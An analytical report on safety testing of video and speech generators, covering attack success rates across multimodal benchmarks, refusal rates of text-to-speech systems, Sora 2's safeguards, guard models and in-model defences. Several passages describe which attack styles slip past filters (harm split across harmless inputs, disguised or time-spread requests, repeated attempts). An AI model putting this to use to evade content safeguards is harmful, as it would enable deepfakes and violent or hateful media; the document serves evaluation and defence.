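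They also compared GPT-4's judgements, based on one frame per second, with those of at least three volunteers per video. The average correlation was 0.826, which they took as support for automatic judging. But a judge can correlate well with people and still miss many harmful videos. For example, GPT-4 flagged 73% of Pika's videos in the "disturbing content" category, while the volunteers flagged 98%.

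*SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 392 requests, each of which combines a text prompt with a starting frame. Many of these pairs are harmful only in combination. In one example, the picture shows two presidential candidates and the text asks for them to hug. Neither input breaks a rule, but the video shows an event that never happened. Some pairs are less subtle, and one example prompt openly describes a stabbing.

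The tests covered three open diffusion models and two commercial services, all from around 2024. GPT-4o scored how unsafe each video was, and a different model scored the video's quality, including how well it followed the prompt.

| Model | Average unsafety score | Average quality score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CogVideoX | 44.5 | 66.8 |
| Open-Sora-Plan 1.2 | 33.6 | 63.2 |
| I2VGen-XL | 31.0 | 50.1 |
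| Kling 1.0 (commercial) | 24.7 | 59.8 |
| Gen-3 Turbo (commercial) | 17.1 | 46.9 |

The unsafety score is not a success rate, so 44.5 doesn't mean that 44.5% of the requests succeeded. The commercial services scored lower, as expected, since they block some requests. But Gen-3 Turbo also had the lowest quality score, and Ma and colleagues found that it did poorly on an innocent request for a dancing woman. Its limited ability probably explains some of its apparent safety, as with the older models in the temporal category. The scores for single categories are also imprecise because each category has only about 40 requests.

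### What Multi2AV-Safety added

*Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) extended testing to generators that accept text, images, audio and video and produce video with sound. Its 11,024 requests cover all 11 combinations of two or more input types and fall into five harm categories of roughly equal size: violence and gore, sexual content, illegal activities, hate and discrimination, and politically sensitive content. It lacks the older benchmarks' categories for misinformation, copyright and the misuse of people's likenesses, so it provides little evidence about the copying of a private person's face or voice.

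The benchmark also records which inputs in each request are harmful. Three reviewers judged each input separately and then the whole request. In 2,350 requests every input is harmful by itself, and in 7,224 only some are. In the remaining 1,450, the inputs are harmful only in combination.

A separate label describes how each request expresses the harm. Of the requests, 6,475 express it directly, 2,849 disguise it, 975 use inputs altered by an attack algorithm, and 725 spread the harm over a sequence of events.

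Jiang and colleagues sent these requests to four generators. LTX-2, MiniMax H3 and daVinci-MagiHuman are open models that generate by denoising. Seedance 2.0, which the researchers accessed through its official API, is a closed service whose architecture is unconfirmed. The clips were five to six seconds long, with resolutions from 448 by 256 to 960 by 576 pixels.

A video counted as a success only if it showed the intended harmful scene in the intended harm category. A video harmful in some other way counted as a failure, so the share of harmful videos may be higher than the success rate. The table gives the success rates in percent.

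| Inputs | Requests | LTX-2 | Seedance 2.0 | MiniMax H3 | daVinci-MagiHuman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text, image | 1,849 | 86.75 | 37.37 | 76.85 | 81.48 |
| Text, audio | 1,700 | 89.24 | 52.59 | Not tested | 70.07 |
| Text, video | 1,300 | 92.00 | 41.85 | 76.08 | Not tested |
| Image, audio | 1,500 | 99.07 | 20.93 | 64.87 | 85.36 |
| Image, video | 1,200 | 92.25 | 18.00 | 75.00 | Not tested |
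| Audio, video | 1,300 | 98.46 | 15.00 | 66.77 | Not tested |
| Text, image, audio | 475 | 88.21 | 48.63 | 73.26 | 74.95 |
| Text, image, video | 325 | 84.92 | 48.31 | 79.08 | Not tested |
| Text, audio, video | 375 | 83.73 | 65.87 | 81.33 | Not tested |
| Image, audio, video | 325 | 92.92 | 5.54 | 69.85 | Not tested |
| All four | 675 | 89.33 | 36.00 | 79.56 | Not tested |
| Overall | 11,024 | 91.65 | 34.02 | 73.20 | 78.76 |

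The overall rates for MiniMax H3 and daVinci-MagiHuman cover only 9,324 and 5,024 requests, respectively. On the three combinations that all four generators share, the rates are 91.8% for LTX-2, 82.1% for daVinci-MagiHuman, 71.7% for MiniMax H3 and 32.3% for Seedance 2.0. The order matches the overall rates, but the gap between daVinci-MagiHuman and MiniMax H3 is almost twice as wide. Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because daVinci-MagiHuman's results leave out 200 of the requests with algorithmically altered inputs.

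### Why refusals matter

Seedance 2.0 returned no video for 3,804 of its 11,024 requests (34.5%), and the researchers counted these as refusals and therefore as failed attacks. Another 31.5% produced a video that didn't show the intended harm. The remaining 34.0% succeeded, and this rate estimates how often a single harmful request gets through. Leaving out the refusals would raise the success rate to 51.9%, which is the share of returned videos that a check on finished outputs would still have to catch.

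Seedance 2.0's 34% comes from testing a service with filters, whereas the other three models were tested without a commercial service's filters. LTX-2's 91.65% measures how often harmful requests succeed without those filters, and someone who builds a service on the model can add them. The gap between the two rates may come from the filters, so it doesn't show that ByteDance trained a safer model.

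By the published counts, Seedance produced the harmful scene for 44.9% of requests with text and 17.2% of those without. LTX-2 produced it more often without text (96.5%) than with it (88.5%), so the lack of a text prompt doesn't in itself make these scenes hard to generate. Seedance's filters may be stricter about pictures, recordings and clips than about words, or the model may be worse at working out what to generate from files without instructions. Refusal counts for each combination of inputs would help to separate these explanations, but the published results give only the total.

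About 29% of requests succeeded on Seedance 2.0 when each input was harmless on its own, not far below the model's overall rate. The rate was 24.3% with two inputs, 44.5% with three and 74.0% with four, although only 50 requests had four. LTX-2's rate on the same groups fell from 85.7% to 77.5% and then 60.0%.

The researchers also took 100 requests, kept one harmful input fixed, and added one, two and then three harmless ones. This isolates the effect of the harmless inputs better, because the harmful material stays the same. Seedance's success rate went from 30% to 28% to 36%, and MiniMax H3's from 79% to 73% to 83%. With 100 requests, differences of this size could easily be chance. LTX-2's rate fell from 97% to 86%.

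Jiang and colleagues built 550 harmless controls but ran them only on guard models, including their own PerceptGuard. They report no figure for how often Seedance 2.0 refuses harmless requests, so it is unclear whether its filters are well targeted or block a great deal of legitimate work.

### Harm that develops over time

Requests that spread the harm over a sequence of events succeeded more often than direct requests on Seedance 2.0, but less often on the open models.

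| Generator | Direct requests | Requests with harm spread over time | Difference in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seedance 2.0 | 31.18% | 42.07% | +10.9 |
| LTX-2 | 96.22% | 88.00% | −8.2 |
| daVinci-MagiHuman | 88.49% | 70.77% | −17.7 |
| MiniMax H3 | 82.06% | 59.52% | −22.5 |

A plausible explanation is that spreading out the harm makes the scene harder to generate, because the model has to put the events together in the right order. It also makes the harm harder for a filter to recognise, because no single input contains it. Without a filter, the first effect dominates, but on a filtered service the second can outweigh it.

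In all 725 of these requests, each input is harmless on its own, whereas every direct request has at least one harmful input. That difference, rather than time, might explain the higher success rate on Seedance 2.0. The benchmark labels another 725 requests as disguised, and these also contain only harmless inputs. By the published counts, about 15.5% of them succeeded on Seedance 2.0, well below 42.07%, so harmless inputs alone don't explain the result. However, the two groups use different scenarios, and a firm conclusion would require testing the same scenarios in both forms.

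In 2024, three of the four models in T2VSafetyBench almost never produced temporal harm, which develops over a sequence of frames. In the newer Multi2AV-Safety, the lowest rate is 42%, on a service with filters. T2VSafetyBench predicted that better models would bring more temporal risk, and this seems to have been right, although the two benchmarks use different requests. Multi2AV-Safety's clips last about five seconds, which leaves little room for a sequence to develop, but Seedance 2.0 can generate 15 seconds.

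### Why judging is difficult

Jiang and colleagues first tried using three multimodal models as automatic judges: Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite. All three gave the same verdict on only 62.29% of the 32,592 outputs. The researchers found that the models missed harm that depended on picture and sound together, as well as harmful text and symbols inside the frames.

The researchers therefore had three experts, each with at least four years of experience in AI safety research, rate every output independently. All three agreed on 96.26% of the outputs, and the researchers used the majority rating for the rest.

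The results depend heavily on the choice of judge. Across all outputs, the experts found 75.6% harmful, while a majority of the automatic judges flagged 49.0%. Seedance's success rate over all its requests would have been about 19% with Gemini as the only judge and about 32% with Qwen, which is close to the experts' 34%. A majority of the automatic judges flagged about 54% of the outputs from each of two open models, LTX-2 and daVinci-MagiHuman, but the experts' rates for the two differed by 13 percentage points.

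Raw agreement can look high just because most items deserve the same label. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $\bar P$ is the average agreement between pairs of judges and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if they assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. For the experts, $\bar P$ is 97.5% and $P_e$ is 62.8%, which gives a kappa of 0.933, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa falls to 0.859 on LTX-2's outputs alone, although the experts were unanimous about as often. This is because they labelled over 90% of its clips harmful, and random labels in those proportions would agree 83% of the time.

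High agreement doesn't prove that the experts were right. They had the same training, and they read a description of the intended harmful scene before judging each clip, which may have made them more likely to see it. A tester could check for this by adding clips generated from harmless requests and pairing some of them with harmful descriptions. If the judges often labelled those clips harmful, the descriptions would be influencing them.

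A sensible compromise for a large test is to have people judge a random sample and use their judgements to estimate the automatic judge's error rates for each harm category and combination of inputs. The 2024 evidence that GPT-4 tracks human judgement on short clips is a poor reason to skip this step for video with sound.

### How precise a rate is

A success rate comes from a limited number of requests, so a repeat of the test with new requests would give a slightly different one. The usual approximate 95% confidence interval for a rate $p$ measured on $n$ requests is

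$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Seedance's highest rate was 65.87%, on 375 requests with text, audio and video. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6587 × 0.3413 / 375) = 0.048, or 4.8 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 71%. The lowest rate, 5.54% of 325 requests with image, audio and video, is too far below this for chance to explain the gap.

The formula works badly for rates near zero. If a tester sends 100 requests and none succeeds, the formula gives an interval of zero width, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Other methods, such as the Wilson interval, work better here.

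The formula also assumes that the requests are independent, but many in this benchmark come from a shared pool of scenarios. A service that blocks one version of a scenario will probably block similar versions. Suppose the 375 requests came from 75 scenarios with five versions each, and results within a scenario had a correlation of 0.5. The test would be only as informative as one with 125 independent requests, and the margin would grow from 4.8 to 8.3 points. Testers should group requests by scenario when computing intervals, and use many different scenarios rather than many versions of a few.

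Estimating a rate near 50% to within five percentage points takes about 385 independent requests. Covering all 11 combinations would take 4,235 requests, which would cost about $6,350 at five seconds each and the earlier price of $0.30 a second. Achieving the same precision for each of five harm categories within each combination would multiply the cost by five, not counting harmless controls or repeated attempts.

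### Speech systems and refusal

For speech, a simpler test is to ask a system to read hateful text aloud and to count the refusals. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with five systems in *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats*, trying each sentence ten times. They divided the systems into conventional text readers and audio-language models, which are general models that process and generate both text and sound.

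They don't report how each system generates its audio, but other published descriptions do for some of them. IndexTTS is autoregressive. OpenAI describes GPT-4o as autoregressive, and GPT-4o-mini-audio and GPT-4o-mini-tts belong to the same family. The Qwen2.5-Omni family, which includes Qwen-omni-turbo, is hybrid, with a flow-matching second stage. The design of Google's reader is not clear from its name. None of the five is confirmed to be a pure diffusion or flow-matching system.

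In each cell below, the first figure is the share of all attempts the system refused, and the second is the share of sentences it refused all ten times.

| System | Kind | 62 English test sentences | 413 hateful English comments | 881 hateful Chinese comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google TTS | Text reader | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| IndexTTS | Text reader | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
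| GPT-4o-mini-audio | Audio-language model | 71.1% / 61.3% | 87.0% / 80.1% | 36.1% / 6.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini-tts | Audio-language model specialised in reading | 10.0% / 8.1% | 42.8% / 13.6% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen-omni-turbo | Audio-language model | 0% / 0% | 9.9% / 9.2% | 2.4% / 0.1% |

The second figure matters more when a user keeps trying. GPT-4o-mini-tts refused 42.8% of attempts on the hateful English comments, but it read 86.4% of the comments aloud at least once in ten tries. GPT-4o-mini-audio did much better on the same comments. Chen and colleagues suggest that specialising the model in reading weakened its safety training. They also suggest that refusal rates were lower on Chinese because of a shortage of Chinese safety data, although the Chinese comments come from different sites and may differ in severity.

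A system with a low refusal rate doesn't always read the text faithfully. The researchers counted a refusal only when a response began with one of a list of known phrases. Qwen-omni-turbo refused 2.4% of attempts on the Chinese comments, but its speech averaged 0.37 on an automatic toxicity score, compared with 0.8 for the text readers on the same comments, so it may often have said something other than the text.

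The two text readers had refusal rates of zero because they are trained to speak the text they receive, whatever it means. Speaking a refusal instead would be an error. Their training data contains no examples of refusing, and they have no step that checks whether the text should be spoken. An audio-language model, by contrast, can generate its own answer to a request, so its developer can train it to refuse.

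The same reasoning applies to a flow-matching text-to-speech model such as F5-TTS, although this study didn't test one. Any refusal has to come from a filter that the operator places before or after the model, so a safety test of such a service is a test of its filters. The test should also cover more than hateful words. A request to transfer money is harmless as text but can be used for fraud when spoken in a relative's voice, so the tester has to vary the reference recording as well as the words.

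## Choosing and placing content safeguards

An operator can stop harmful content by checking the request, any reference media the user uploads, the intermediate results during denoising, the finished frames, the soundtrack, or the clip when someone shares it. Checking early saves computing time because the service hasn't generated anything yet, but checking late gives the operator better evidence because the video exists.

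| Place | What a safeguard can check | Added cost | Typical miss | If the weights are public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request | The prompt and any rewritten version of it | Very low | Harm that the words only imply, or that another file contains | The user can remove it |
| Reference media | Faces, apparent age, voices, known illegal images | Low | Lack of consent; files that are harmful only together | The user can remove it |
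| Denoising | Text vectors, attention, rough previews of the clip | Varies widely; stopping a clip early saves time | Harm unlike the examples used to build the safeguard | The user can remove an add-on; a change to the weights stays until someone retrains them |
| Finished frames | The pictures and their order | A full generation, plus a check that grows with the number of frames | Brief events; harm that depends on the sound | The user can remove it |
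| Sound and transcript | Words, and sometimes voices and other sounds | A full generation, plus transcription | Tone, music and whose voice it is | The user can remove it |
| Sharing | The published clip, its caption, comments and user reports | Low for software, high for human reviewers | Clips that people pass on privately | It still works on platforms that check uploads |

Several checks in a row help most when they fail on different requests. Suppose a prompt filter misses 20% of harmful requests and an output check misses 5%. If the failures are unrelated, 1% of harmful requests get past both. If every request that gets past the output check also gets past the prompt filter, 5% get through, and the prompt filter only saves computing time. False alarms also add up, so two checks that each block 3% of harmless requests can together block almost 6%.

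### The safeguards around Sora 2

OpenAI's Sora 2, which no longer exists, had safeguards at most of these places, and OpenAI published some figures on how well they worked. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reported on 24 March 2026 that OpenAI would close the app, the website and the programming interface, and noted that Sora used a lot of scarce computing power. The website and app closed in April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* and The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026* both gave 24 September 2026 as the closing date for the programming interface.

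OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes the safeguards at launch but not the model's architecture. Text and image classifiers checked each request, and the service refused any that they flagged. After generation, other checks covered the video frames, a written description of the scene and a transcript of the speech. These checks included classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a multimodal model OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies. The thresholds were stricter for users who might be under 18.

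OpenAI tested the output checks with thousands of adversarial prompts collected through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get around the rules. It ran the prompts through a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse requests, and checked how the safeguards handled the resulting videos. The metric "not_unsafe" is recall, the share of harmful videos that the checks blocked, and "not_overrefuse" is the share of harmless videos that they let through.

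| Category | Harmful videos blocked | Harmless videos let through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Adult nudity or sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Adult nudity or sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |

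OpenAI blocked almost all the self-harm videos, but also 5.4% of the harmless ones in that category. For extremism, it missed more harmful videos but blocked fewer than 1% of the harmless ones. Blocking more strictly for self-harm looks reasonable if a missed self-harm video does more damage than a wrongly blocked one.

These are good results, but they come from OpenAI's own test, and the card doesn't give the number of videos in each category. OpenAI also used its red-teaming findings to tune its filters and thresholds, so the checks may do better on these prompts than on new kinds of attack. The table has no row for fraud or for deceptive videos of real people, which OpenAI says classifiers often can't detect because the deception depends on context.

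The figures are also for a single attempt. If 4.9% of violent videos get past the output check and attempts are independent, a user who generates 20 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The request filters would stop some of these attempts. OpenAI also used software and human review to look for patterns of misuse, and penalised the users responsible. Such account-level checks are the natural defence against repeated attempts, because a check on a single clip doesn't take earlier ones into account.

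### Checking whether a real person has consented

At launch, OpenAI restricted uploads of all videos and of images showing photorealistic people. It didn't offer text-to-video generation of public figures, and it blocked videos of other real people unless they had consented through a feature called cameo.

By March 2026 OpenAI had renamed cameos "characters". According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), people who made a character of themselves decided who could use their appearance and voice, and could withdraw permission. They could also see and delete every video that included them, even drafts by other users.

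The same page describes an easier option, which let a user upload a photograph of family or friends after attesting that the people in it had consented. This protects people much less than a character does, because the uploader makes the statement and the page mentions no check with the people pictured. Someone who wants to animate a photograph of an ex-partner can lie about consent. OpenAI partly made up for this by placing stricter limits on the content of these videos than on videos made with characters, and even stricter limits when the images showed children. The page gives no figures on how often users falsely claimed consent.

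CapCut blocks input images with real faces in Seedance 2.0, which avoids the need to check consent but also prevents filmmakers from using images of actors who have agreed. Letting consenting people enrol their faces seems the best compromise for a hosted service, though the service must still verify that each person is enrolling their own face.

### Guard models that read every input

Many guard models process only text or only text and images, which leaves gaps in a service that also accepts audio and video. Jiang and colleagues tested eight existing models and their own, PerceptGuard, on the 11,024 harmful requests in Multi2AV-Safety. They also measured false positives on 550 harmless combinations of inputs and on 428 harder text-image pairs that look harmful in part but are harmless as a whole.

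| Guard | Inputs it reads | Recall | False positives, 550 controls | False positives, 428 hard pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeWatch-8B | Video, with any text | 9.72% | Not reported | Not reported |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason | Text | 32.11% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Nemotron-Guard-3.5 | Text, images | 33.90% | Not reported | 78.27% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | Text | 35.52% | Not reported | Not reported |
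| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | Text, images | 40.06% | Not reported | 56.07% |
| SingGuard-4B | Text, images | 59.58% | Not reported | 68.22% |
| Qwen3-Omni | All | 61.35% | 10.18% | 64.95% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni | All | 71.50% | 24.00% | 66.59% |
| PerceptGuard | All | 86.06% | 8.55% | 42.52% |

Recall counts a request as missed even when the guard couldn't read any of its inputs. Only 6,699 of the requests contain text, so a text-only guard could score at most 60.8%. Qwen3Guard scored 35.52%, which means it caught about 58% of the requests with text. Lack of access explains less of SafeWatch's low recall, because about half the requests contain a video and it caught at most one in five of those.

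SingGuard had a higher recall than PerceptGuard on requests with only text and an image (96.3% against 85.2%). An operator whose service accepts nothing else might prefer it for that reason, but SingGuard also flagged 68% of the hard harmless pairs, so at least some of its recall comes from flagging a large share of all requests.

Even a safeguard that reads every input can miss a harmful one when the others are harmless. In the experiment that kept one harmful input fixed and added up to three harmless ones, Qwen3-Omni's recall fell from 79% to 60% and GuardReasoner-Omni's from 73% to 56%. The models gave the harmful input less weight when it appeared among harmless material.

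### How PerceptGuard learns to combine inputs

PerceptGuard starts from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an open model that accepts text, images, sound and video. Jiang and colleagues trained it to classify each request as harmful or safe, explain the verdict, identify how the request expresses the harm, and keep the risk score of a whole request consistent with the scores of its parts. Nearly all of the 87,211 training examples came from GuardReasoner-Omni's training set.

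The last objective addresses the dilution problem directly. Let $r_J$ be the risk score of the whole request and $r_i$ the score of input $i$ on its own, all between 0 and 1. The training adds one of three penalties:

$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{composed}} &= \max\{0,\; 0.2 + \max_i r_i - r_J\} \\
L_{\text{diluted}} &= \max\{0,\; r_h - r_J - 0.05\} \\
L_{\text{benign}} &= \max\{0,\; r_J - \max_i r_i - 0.05\}
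\end{aligned}
$$

The composed penalty applies when inputs that are harmless separately are harmful together, and pushes the joint score at least 0.2 above the highest separate score. For example, if a text scores 0.10, a photograph scores 0.15 and their harmful combination scores only 0.20, the penalty is 0.2 + 0.15 − 0.20 = 0.15, and training raises the joint score. The diluted penalty applies when exactly one input is harmful, and keeps harmless additions from lowering the score much. The benign penalty keeps the score of a harmless combination from rising without reason. Because the penalties compare scores only with each other, they can be zero while a harmful combination still scores below the threshold of 0.5, and the ordinary classification objective must then raise its score further.

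In use, PerceptGuard reads the request once and outputs a score. It can write an explanation if an operator asks for one, but skipping this saves time. Training on explanations still improved recall on the benchmark, which was 71.43% with classification alone, 76.24% after adding the consistency penalties, 82.18% after adding explanations, and 86.06% with all four objectives.

The main reason for caution is that the same team built the guard and the benchmark. They kept the benchmark's individual requests, scenarios and exact attack templates out of the training data, but they added 836 training examples made with five attack methods that they also used to build parts of the benchmark. The results by type of request fit this concern.

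| How the request expresses the harm | Qwen3-Omni | GuardReasoner-Omni | PerceptGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directly | 73.82% | 85.93% | 85.39% |
| In disguise | 39.28% | 51.00% | 83.12% |
| Through algorithmically altered inputs | 52.31% | 49.95% | 94.87% |
| Spread over a sequence of events | 48.83% | 52.14% | 91.72% |

PerceptGuard has no advantage over GuardReasoner-Omni on direct requests. Its lead comes entirely from the three types for which its training data included matching attack methods. Learning from known attacks is useful because real attackers reuse them, but the 86% figure probably overstates how well PerceptGuard would handle attacks unlike those in its training data. A test with new methods from another team would settle this. PerceptGuard caught 99.12% of the harmful requests in Omni-SafetyBench, which other researchers built. However, a version trained only to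 classify caught 99.35%, so that benchmark is too easy to show what the extra training objectives add.

The false positive rates need similarly careful interpretation. Jiang and colleagues made the 550 controls by removing the harmful inputs from harmful requests, so the controls are fairly ordinary. PerceptGuard wrongly flagged 47 of them and Qwen3-Omni 56, a difference that could easily be chance. PerceptGuard flagged 42.52% of the hard pairs, the lowest rate of the six guards tested but still far too high for automatic refusal. Part of the reason may be that only three of its 5,118 training examples with both text and an image were safe, so it had little chance to learn what a harmless pair looks like.

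Even the lower false-positive rate causes problems when most requests are harmless. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, PerceptGuard would flag about 86 of those and about 846 harmless ones. An operator could raise the threshold, which would lower recall, or send flagged requests to a slower check instead of refusing them.

### Stopping a video during denoising

A detector inside the generator can judge what a clip is turning into before the service has paid for all of it. Pang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation*, developed an early version for video called Latent Variable Defense (LVD). At any step, the noise estimate gives a preview of the finished latent:

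$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-s}\;\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{s}}$$

Here $\hat\epsilon$ is the estimated noise, and $s$ sets how much of the original signal remains at step $t$. LVD decodes the preview into a rough video and gives it to a classifier trained for that step. After a fixed number of steps, LVD stops generation if enough classifiers have labelled their previews unsafe. A flow-matching model allows a similar preview, although Pang and colleagues didn't test one.

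They tested LVD on three diffusion models, each running 50 steps. Paid participants had labelled videos from one model, and the researchers used those labels to help annotate the rest. The table gives the most accurate voting rule after 3 and after 20 steps.

| Model | Harmful caught / harmless allowed, 3 steps | Harmful caught / harmless allowed, 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MagicTime | 91% / 90% | 99% / 98% |
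| AnimateDiff | 89% / 93% | 95% / 88% |
| VideoCrafter | 80% / 87% | 94% / 87% |

The researchers chose the best rule on the same videos they used to report its accuracy, so these figures are slightly optimistic. Their claimed tenfold saving in computing applies to the early setting, not the most accurate one. Stopping MagicTime after three steps takes 5 seconds, compared with 34 seconds for 20 steps and 85 seconds for a full run. These times are proportional to the number of steps, so they probably exclude the time needed to decode and classify the previews.

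A service saves time only on the clips it stops. If 1% of requests are harmful, stopping all of them immediately would save about 1% of the computing, and the detectors would add work to the other 99%. The saving is smaller on faster models. The version of MiniMax H3 tested in Multi2AV-Safety runs eight steps, so three steps would already be more than a third of the generation.

Pang and colleagues compared LVD with a classifier that checks the finished MagicTime video. The finished-video classifier caught 98% of harmful videos but allowed only 56% of harmless ones. LVD's classifier for the first step alone did about as badly on harmless videos, allowing 68%. Much of LVD's advantage therefore seems to come from combining many votes, and an operator could also try combining the votes of several classifiers on the finished video.

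LVD was also 96% to 99% accurate after 20 steps on videos from SneakyPrompt, an attack that disguises prompts to get past filters. This is encouraging, but SneakyPrompt wasn't designed to fool LVD. A convincing test would use an adaptive attack, where the attacker knows about the defence and optimises against it. Changing the task exposed some weakness. When detectors trained on text-to-video output checked image-to-video clips from AnimateDiff, recall after 20 steps was 87% under the majority-style rule above, but only 21% under a rule that required every classifier to agree.

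### Removing concepts and weakening attention

Other defences inside the model are designed to turn a harmful request into a harmless video. SAFREE treats a harmful concept as a set of directions in the space of text vectors, and removes the part of the prompt that lies along them before the vectors reach the denoising network. In the simplest form of this idea, a vector $e$ becomes $e - UU^{\top}e$, where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors for the harmful directions. VideoEraser also adjusts the text vectors, and then guides the noise estimates away from the unwanted concept during denoising. Neither method changes the model's original weights.

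Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCA*, intervene in cross-attention, where the video takes in information from the prompt. They first run harmless prompts and record the normal range of attention values at selected steps and layers. During a new generation, SafeCA measures how far each value $a$ is from the normal mean $\mu$, and weakens the text vectors that exceed a limit $\tau$:

$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sqrt{\text{variance}}}, \qquad g = e^{-0.7\,\max(0,\; z - \tau)}$$

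A value two units above the limit gives $g = e^{-1.4} \approx 0.25$, which cuts that word's contribution to about a quarter. Two further corrections restrict how much any word can dominate and pull the overall pattern back towards that of harmless prompts. The suggested limit is the 85th percentile of the harmless samples, so about 15% of them exceed it and the design will inevitably change some harmless videos.

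Liang and colleagues compared these methods on two open models, Open-Sora and CogVideo. They describe both as diffusion models, which suggests the second is CogVideoX, since the original CogVideo from 2022 is autoregressive. T2VShield, another competing defence, rewrites the prompt and checks the finished video. The last column gives the structural similarity (SSIM) between videos made with and without the defence from 100 harmless prompts, where 1 means identical.

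| Defence | Attack success, Open-Sora | Attack success, CogVideo | CogVideo, judged by people | Similarity of harmless videos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.32% | 62.14% | 60.41% | 1 |
| Keyword filter | 50.12% | 49.29% | 53.62% | 1 |
| SAFREE | 38.15% | 36.51% | 32.16% | 0.19 |
| VideoEraser | 41.56% | 31.14% | 29.11% | 0.11 |
| T2VShield | 29.53% | 34.29% | 39.17% | 0.38 |
| SafeCA | 23.41% | 27.56% | 33.41% | 0.34 |

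The abstract's claim that SafeCA cuts attack success by about 20% is relative to T2VShield. Compared with no defence, the cut is about 55% on both CogVideo and Open-Sora. SafeCA isn't clearly the best method on CogVideo, where human judges found more successful attacks with it than with VideoEraser or SAFREE. Even on Open-Sora, almost a quarter of the attacks still worked, so a service would need other checks as well.

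An SSIM of 0.34 means that users get a noticeably different video from the one the model would otherwise have made, though not necessarily a worse one. SafeCA's videos were about as smooth from frame to frame as undefended ones, but the frame-to-frame changes with SAFREE and VideoEraser were three to four times as large, which suggests flicker or unstable motion. A separate measure of how far the meaning drifts from the undefended video rose with each added part of SafeCA, from 0.018 to 0.032, although the paper describes the last increase as a reduction.

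Liang and colleagues report that SafeCA added 0.1 seconds per video, compared with 17.1 for T2VShield. They list 545 seconds for SAFREE and 673 for VideoEraser but describe T2VShield's overhead as the highest, so the two larger figures may include the time taken to generate the video. They ran all the rival methods themselves, and each method's own developers might have tuned it better.

The attacks in these tests included prompts optimised to get past ordinary filters, but the paper reports none optimised against SafeCA. An attacker targeting SafeCA would look for prompts that preserve the harmful meaning while keeping attention within its normal range. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that SafeCA may miss harm that develops over a long stretch of a video, which matters more as clips get longer.

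For closed models, whose attention values outsiders can't read, a proposed defence uses the signals to find suspicious words and then rewrites the prompt. The proposal is illustrated with a single example on Sora, which is too little to estimate how well it works.

### How many frames to check

A finished-video check has to choose which frames to look at. Suppose it takes frames at a regular interval, starting from a random point. The chance that it hits an event of length $d$ with an interval of length $T$ is

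$$P(\text{hit}) = \min(1,\; d/T)$$

A check that samples one frame a second misses a half-second event half the time. Sampling more frames reduces these misses but gives the classifier more chances to raise a false alarm. If the false alarm rate is $p$ per frame and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ frames is $1 - (1-p)^n$. The table applies both formulas to a ten-second clip at 24 frames a second, with $p$ = 0.1%.

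| Frames checked per second | Frames in total | Chance of hitting a half-second event | Chance of hitting a three-frame event | Harmless clips flagged, if errors are independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 12.5% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 20 | 100% | 25% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 40 | 100% | 50% | 3.9% |
| 24 | 240 | 100% | 100% | 21.3% |

The 21% figure is too pessimistic because neighbouring frames look almost the same. A classifier that mistakes ketchup for blood in one frame will probably do so in the next, and correct verdicts will probably repeat too. If all frames within a second always got the same verdict, the 240 frames would behave like ten independent ones, and the rate would be about 1%. An operator should measure false alarms on whole clips, because the rate for clips can't be calculated from the single-frame rate alone.

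The same similarity limits the gain in recall from checking more frames. If a classifier fails to recognise a weapon because of the camera angle, 11 more frames from the same angle won't help much. Requiring several flagged frames in a row removes isolated false alarms, but it also misses events that last only a frame or two.

For most services, running a fast classifier on two frames a second seems a sensible start, with extra frames at cuts and sudden movements. A slower multimodal model can then check the frames of each flagged stretch in order. Some harm appears only across a sequence of frames, so this second model should also check a sample of the clips the classifier passed. The *BadVideo* tests described earlier suggest giving this model many frames at once, which makes each check slow.

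### Checking speech and other sound

OpenAI scanned transcripts of the speech that Sora generated and blocked attempts to imitate living musicians or existing songs, while admitting that perfect protection for audio is difficult. Transcripts take little compute to check because they are only text, but they omit the speaker's identity and tone, as well as wordless sounds such as gunshots and screams.

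Guards that analyse audio directly still perform unevenly across types of harmful speech. Jiang and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful items caught with the share of flagged items that are harmful. PerceptGuard scored 100% on spoken versions of harmful requests from AdvBench but 48% on MuTox, a multilingual collection of toxic speech, even though its training data included 4,231 MuTox recordings. On MuTox, Qwen3-Omni scored 35% and GuardReasoner-Omni 42%. An operator can't assume that a guard that catches clear harmful requests in speech will also catch ordinary abuse.

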